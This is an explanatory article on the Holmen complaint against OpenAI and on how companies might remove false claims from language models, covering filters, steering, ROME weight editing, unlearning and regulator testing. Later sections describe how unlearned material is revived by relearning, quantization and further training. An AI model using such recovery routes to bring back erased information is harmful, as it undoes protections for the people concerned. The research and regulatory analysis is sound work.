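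When Holmen first complained to OpenAI, he got what noyb calls a "template-answer". OpenAI had given a fuller answer in an earlier dispute over a public figure's date of birth. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), the company said it could not correct the date and could only block it on certain prompts. OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) quotes the company as saying that factual accuracy in language models "remains an area of active research".

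No regulator has decided either case. noyb argued that Norway's regulator could rule on Holmen's complaint itself because OpenAI's Dublin office had no real power over the model. But the Irish Data Protection Commission became the lead authority, and in late November 2026 noyb still listed the case as pending. The complaint about the date of birth reached the Irish regulator's complaints unit in January 2025 and was unresolved that December, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

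The regulator may first have to decide whether the GDPR covers the story. In their October 2026 article *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen and Per Meyerdierks ask whether every invented statement about a real person is personal data. They suggest that the answer depends on whether the statement looks like fact or fiction. ChatGPT's story about Holmen looked like fact because it included his full name, a date and a prison sentence.

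### What there is to remove

If a bank has the wrong birth date for a customer, a clerk can find the entry and change it. ChatGPT's model has no such entry for Holmen. It produces a reply by repeatedly estimating which word is likely to come next, and its weights make some replies more likely than others. An invented statement does not reproduce an error in the training data, as Jansen and Meyerdierks point out, so there may never have been a document that called Holmen a murderer.

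Research on another model suggests how such a story could arise. In March 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to decline questions about people by default, but that certain internal features suppressed this tendency when a name was familiar. When the researchers switched on those features for a made-up person, Michael Batkin, the model said he played chess. ChatGPT may have recognised Holmen's name in a similar way and then made up the rest, but outsiders can't check this.

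A company can therefore try to stop the reply from reaching users, or to change whatever in the weights makes it likely. The table lists the main methods.

| Method | What the company has to do | What happens to the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Block the output | Add a filter that stops certain replies | Hidden; the model can still produce it |
| Supply correct text | Search the web, or insert a note, when someone asks | Hidden while the text is there and the model follows it |
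| Steer the model | Alter its internal values during each run | Hidden while the steering is on |
| Train further, including "unlearning" | Adjust the weights using examples | Less likely, but it may come back |
| Edit the weights | Calculate a change to selected weights | Replaced for some questions, but perhaps not for others |
| Retrain without the data | Remove documents and train a new model | Gone if it came from those documents, but the new model could invent it again |

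### Changing the answer without changing the weights

The simplest method is to block the output. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had earlier described him as guilty of bribery that he had helped to expose. A filter like this requires no knowledge of the model, but it also blocks true statements about the person and about anyone else with the same name. noyb objects that the false information remains in the system, and that the GDPR applies to data a company holds internally as well as to data it shares.

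Supplying correct text has already worked for Holmen, at least for his original question. ChatGPT now searches the web when someone asks about a person, and noyb accepts that it has stopped calling him a murderer. The underlying model may still tend to produce the story, so it could return if a search fails or if a developer uses the model without search. This fix also relies on a web page that describes the person correctly, which most private people don't have.

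Steering is a more technical method, in which engineers add a fixed set of numbers to the values a model computes as it runs, pushing its replies towards or away from a topic. In 2024 Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, which then kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Steering requires access to the model's internals, and it may work no better than a written instruction. AxBench, a 2025 paper by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, compared ways of making two small models write about chosen concepts. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than every steering method tested.

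In a follow-up study the same year, Wu and colleagues trained a new steering method that came closer to matching the performance of prompting. When used to suppress a concept, it also withstood user tricks that defeated a written instruction. That is closer to what Holmen needs, since an instruction to avoid false claims about him is useless if a user can get the model to ignore it. But steering doesn't change the model's weights, so it works only while it is on.

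### How to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Editing the weights seems closer to what noyb asked for. The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used it to make GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, treat the Eiffel Tower as if it were in Rome.

GPT-J splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each as a long list of numbers. The lists pass through 28 layers. Each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both modules add their results to the token's list.

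Meng and colleagues first looked for the place where such models recall a fact, using a method they called causal tracing. It runs the same sentence three times:

1. In the normal run, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", and the researchers save its internal values.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens for "Eiffel Tower", so the model no longer knows which building the sentence is about and "Paris" becomes unlikely.
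3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but copy the saved values back in at one token and one layer, or a few neighbouring layers. If "Paris" becomes likely again, those values carried information about the answer.

The third run is repeated at every position to make a map. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, show one for the Space Needle, where the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the normal run and 0.001 in the corrupted one. If restoring some values raised it to 0.462, they would have recovered half of what the noise destroyed:

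(0.462 − 0.001) ÷ (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.5

Across 1,000 facts, Meng and colleagues found strong effects just before the answer, which is unsurprising, and also in the middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject's name. They concluded that these MLPs work like a lookup table, in which a "key" that identifies the subject retrieves a "value" that holds facts about it.

ROME changes one entry in this table. It leaves alone the MLP's first matrix, which helps to produce the key, and alters the second, which turns the key into the value:

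*W*′ = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*′)ᵀ

Λ = (*v*′ − *Wk*′) ÷ ((*C*⁻¹*k*′)ᵀ*k*′)

- *W* is the second matrix before the edit, and *W*′ is the same matrix afterwards.
- *k*′ is the key for "Eiffel Tower". ROME reads it from the MLP at the last token of the name and averages it over about 50 short random texts that end with the name.
- *v*′ is the new value. A search finds a list of numbers that makes the model answer "Rome" when it replaces the MLP's output, while changing as little as possible how the model completes "Eiffel Tower is a".
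- *C* records how keys usually vary together, estimated from Wikipedia text, and *C*⁻¹ is its inverse. It steers the change away from directions that many other keys share.
- Λ is a column of numbers that sets the size and direction of the change. *Wk*′ is the old value, so *v*′ − *Wk*′ is the difference between the new value and the old.
- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row.

A column multiplied by a row gives a matrix with a rank of one, which is where the method gets its name. Multiplying *W*′ by *k*′ gives exactly *v*′, so the tower's key now retrieves "Rome".

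A small example shows what happens to other buildings. Suppose each key and value has only two numbers, and the numbers in a value stand for Paris and Rome. Suppose also that *C* is the identity matrix, so it has no effect. The rows of *W* are (1, 1) and (0, 0). The tower's key is (1, 0) and the Louvre's is (0.1, 1).

| | Value before the edit (Paris, Rome) | Value after the edit (Paris, Rome) |
|---|---|---|
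| Eiffel Tower | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Louvre | (1.1, 0) | (1, 0.1) |

Here Λ is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the rows of *W*′ are (0, 1) and (1, 0). *W*′ now maps the tower to Rome. It still maps the Louvre to Paris, but the Louvre's output has shifted slightly because its key overlaps a little with the tower's. An edit does more damage to other subjects whose keys overlap more with the edited subject's key.

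The edited GPT-J also applied the new statement when answering related questions. When asked how to get from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower, it described a train journey to Rome, and it placed the tower across from the Vatican. In 2,000 test edits, the new answer became more likely than the old one 99.9% of the time, and 99.1% of the time when the researchers reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that should not have changed, such as the Louvre, the right answer was more likely 78.9% of the time, compared with 83.0% before any edit.

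Plain fine-tuning, the remedy noyb named, did much worse on these subjects. It made GPT-J give the new answer every time, but for similar subjects the model then gave the right answer the higher probability only 10.3% of the time. A version that limited the changes to the weights raised this to 78.6%, but the new answer carried over to only 47.9% of the reworded prompts. A company that fine-tuned a model to call Holmen innocent would have to check that the model had not also started calling real murderers innocent.

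ROME edits one association in one direction, so changing a model's answer to "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" might not change its answer to "Who killed two boys in Trondheim in 2020?" It also needs a replacement for the old fact, and for a private person the best answer is usually that the model doesn't know. Meng and colleagues warn that even after a successful edit, a model will guess plausible new facts with no basis in evidence. They built ROME to study how models store knowledge, not as a practical way to correct them on a large scale.

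### Knowing where a fact is and knowing how to change it

ROME seemed to show that researchers could change a fact because they had found where the model stored it. Hase and colleagues tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they compared where tracing located it with how well ROME overwrote it at nine different layers. If location matters, an edit should work best at the layers where tracing locates the fact.

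Tracing did not show which layer would be best to edit. At layer 6, which ROME normally edits in GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful where tracing showed a stronger effect (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers there was almost no relationship. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Some layers were better to edit regardless of where a particular fact seemed to be.

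Hase and colleagues then tried other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it, which is closer to Holmen's request. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

The likely reason is that a model builds up its answer over many layers, each adding to the result so far. An edit at one layer can add enough to outweigh what the others contribute, so it can work even if the editor doesn't know where the original information is. Tracing shows where information about the answer travels during a run, but an editor needs to know where a change will alter the answer.

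This means that explaining a model and correcting it are separate abilities, though people who ask to look inside a system often expect to get both. A company could give a regulator convincing evidence of where its model stores a claim about Holmen and still fail to remove the claim. It could also change the model's answer without understanding how the model had produced the old one. Editing the weights requires white-box access, but it may not require an accurate account of the mechanism.

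The finding covers only short English statements of fact, fairly small models, and methods that work on whole layers. Hase and colleagues think interpretability will probably help with editing at some point. They measured success by how likely the new answer became, or how unlikely the old one became, but an edit can succeed by that measure without removing the old information from the model.

Newer evidence suggests that location does matter. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built models with information placed in known locations. They took profiles of fictional people from an existing dataset, with details such as email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driving licences. They divided the profiles into six groups and, when training on each group, updated only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then used existing unlearning methods to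 try to remove half of the groups.

The methods did well when judged by the models' answers, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the information back. When Boglioni and colleagues specified which weights a simple method should change, it erased the information well and the erasure withstood the attacks. So the choice of weights may matter little for overriding an answer but a great deal for erasing the underlying information. Nobody knows which weights to change in an ordinary model like the one behind ChatGPT, and Hase and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt that causal tracing can identify them.

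### Corrections that fail and statements that return

Even overriding a model's answer is harder than early results suggested. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six editing methods to correct a model's wrong answers. Such methods score about 96% on the usual tests, but they averaged 38.5% when the model had to answer normally.

One question used to test edited models asks whom the photographer Grete Stern married. The answer is Horacio Coppola. The usual test supplies the correct words as the model goes along, so the model is given "Horacio" before it has to produce "Coppola", even if it would have started with another name. The test also stops after the last word of the correct answer, so it doesn't detect anything false that follows. In realistic use, some edited models gave the right answer and then added wrong information.

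Another common test, described in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025), counts an edit as successful if the model assigns the new fact a higher probability than the old one. A model that called Holmen innocent 30% of the time and a murderer 20% of the time would pass. Holmen would need a stricter test, like the one in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025), which requires the model to state the new fact and not mention the old one anywhere in a reply of up to 50 tokens.

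Edits also interfere with each other. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 corrections to the same model one after another, the success rate fell to about 10%. A company with hundreds of millions of users could receive that many requests quickly, so a method that works for one complainant may fail for many, a problem that filters and web searches don't have.

Unlearning methods train a model to stop producing certain material while keeping its other abilities, but the material often comes back. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), existing methods lost much of their effect after 75 steps of further training on a small part of the forgotten news articles, and the models' internal values could still contain information that their answers no longer showed. This could affect Holmen because, although an ordinary user can't train OpenAI's model, OpenAI can, and companies keep training their models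 to improve them. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that training on separate, harmless data can also revive forgotten material.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) lists other ways researchers have recovered such material, including a single step of further training. Another is quantization, in which a company stores the weights less precisely to make a model cheaper to run. If unlearning changed a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, rounding to one decimal place erases the change because both values become 0.5.

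Methods are improving. The one in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resisted retraining on the forgotten material better than several rivals, though not as well as a model that had never seen it. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) offers a cheap repair for models that a company has since trained further. The company saves the difference between the weights before and after unlearning, and adds it again after each update:

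repaired weights = updated weights + (unlearned weights − original weights)

This worked better with the paper's own unlearning method than with the others it tested.

Researchers judge all these methods against retraining from scratch without the data. noyb says that only such retraining can currently make Holmen absolutely sure that the output is gone. That argument is strong for memorised material, such as a real phone number, but weaker for an invented story, because there may be no document to leave out. A new model that had never seen Holmen's name might still make something up about him. Leaving out every page that mentions him would also remove the news reports that the story was false.

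Holmen's conversation with ChatGPT is the one document that might matter. noyb points out that OpenAI trains on users' ChatGPT conversations by default, so the false reply could become training data. OpenAI could keep the conversation out of future training without knowing anything about the model's weights.

### What a regulator could check

A regulator can learn a good deal by questioning the model. It could ask about Holmen in several languages and wordings, with web search on and off, and in every version of the model that OpenAI sells. It should also ask about the murders, to see whether the model names Holmen. It should keep its exact questions secret until OpenAI has finished its correction, so that the company can't prepare the model for those questions alone.

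Checking whether the model still calls Holmen a murderer would require asking many times, because its replies vary. If 1 reply in 1,000 still did so, a test of 300 replies would miss the problem about 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰), and a test of 3,000 would miss it about 5% of the time. Generating 3,000 replies takes little computing power, but the test covers only the questions asked, and a clean result for one version of the model is weak evidence about the next.

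The regulator could also ask for records of which methods OpenAI used, what side effects it found, whether it tests again after each update, and whether it excluded Holmen's conversation from training. These records matter because a filter and a real change to the model can look the same from outside. If the company lets customers fine-tune the model, the regulator could test it without inspecting the weights, by training it on harmless text and checking whether the story comes back.

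It could not find out in this way whether the model's internal values still connect Holmen with murder, or whether a determined expert with the weights could recover the story. Access to the weights would allow stronger tests but not proof, since failing to recover a statement doesn't show that nobody can. A test that retrains the model is also harder to interpret for a false statement than for a secret, because a model trained on sentences that call Holmen a murderer will say so, whatever OpenAI did first. An expert would have to train the model on the same story with Holmen's name and with invented names, and compare the results. If the model learned the story much faster about Holmen, that would suggest that some of the original association remained.

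How much of this evidence the regulator needs depends on what the law protects. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board said that regulators must judge case by case whether a model itself contains personal data, partly by how likely it is that someone could extract the data. If noyb is right that internal data must be accurate too, hiding the story is not enough, and the regulator would have to demand evidence that nobody yet knows how to supply in full. If the duty is mainly to stop people from receiving false statements, OpenAI can meet it with filters, searches and repeated tests.

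The words "every reasonable step" seem to require some measures but not others. Retraining an entire model for one man is probably not reasonable, especially when it might not work. Testing each new version for a false accusation that the company already knows about takes little work, and OpenAI could have started as soon as Holmen complained.
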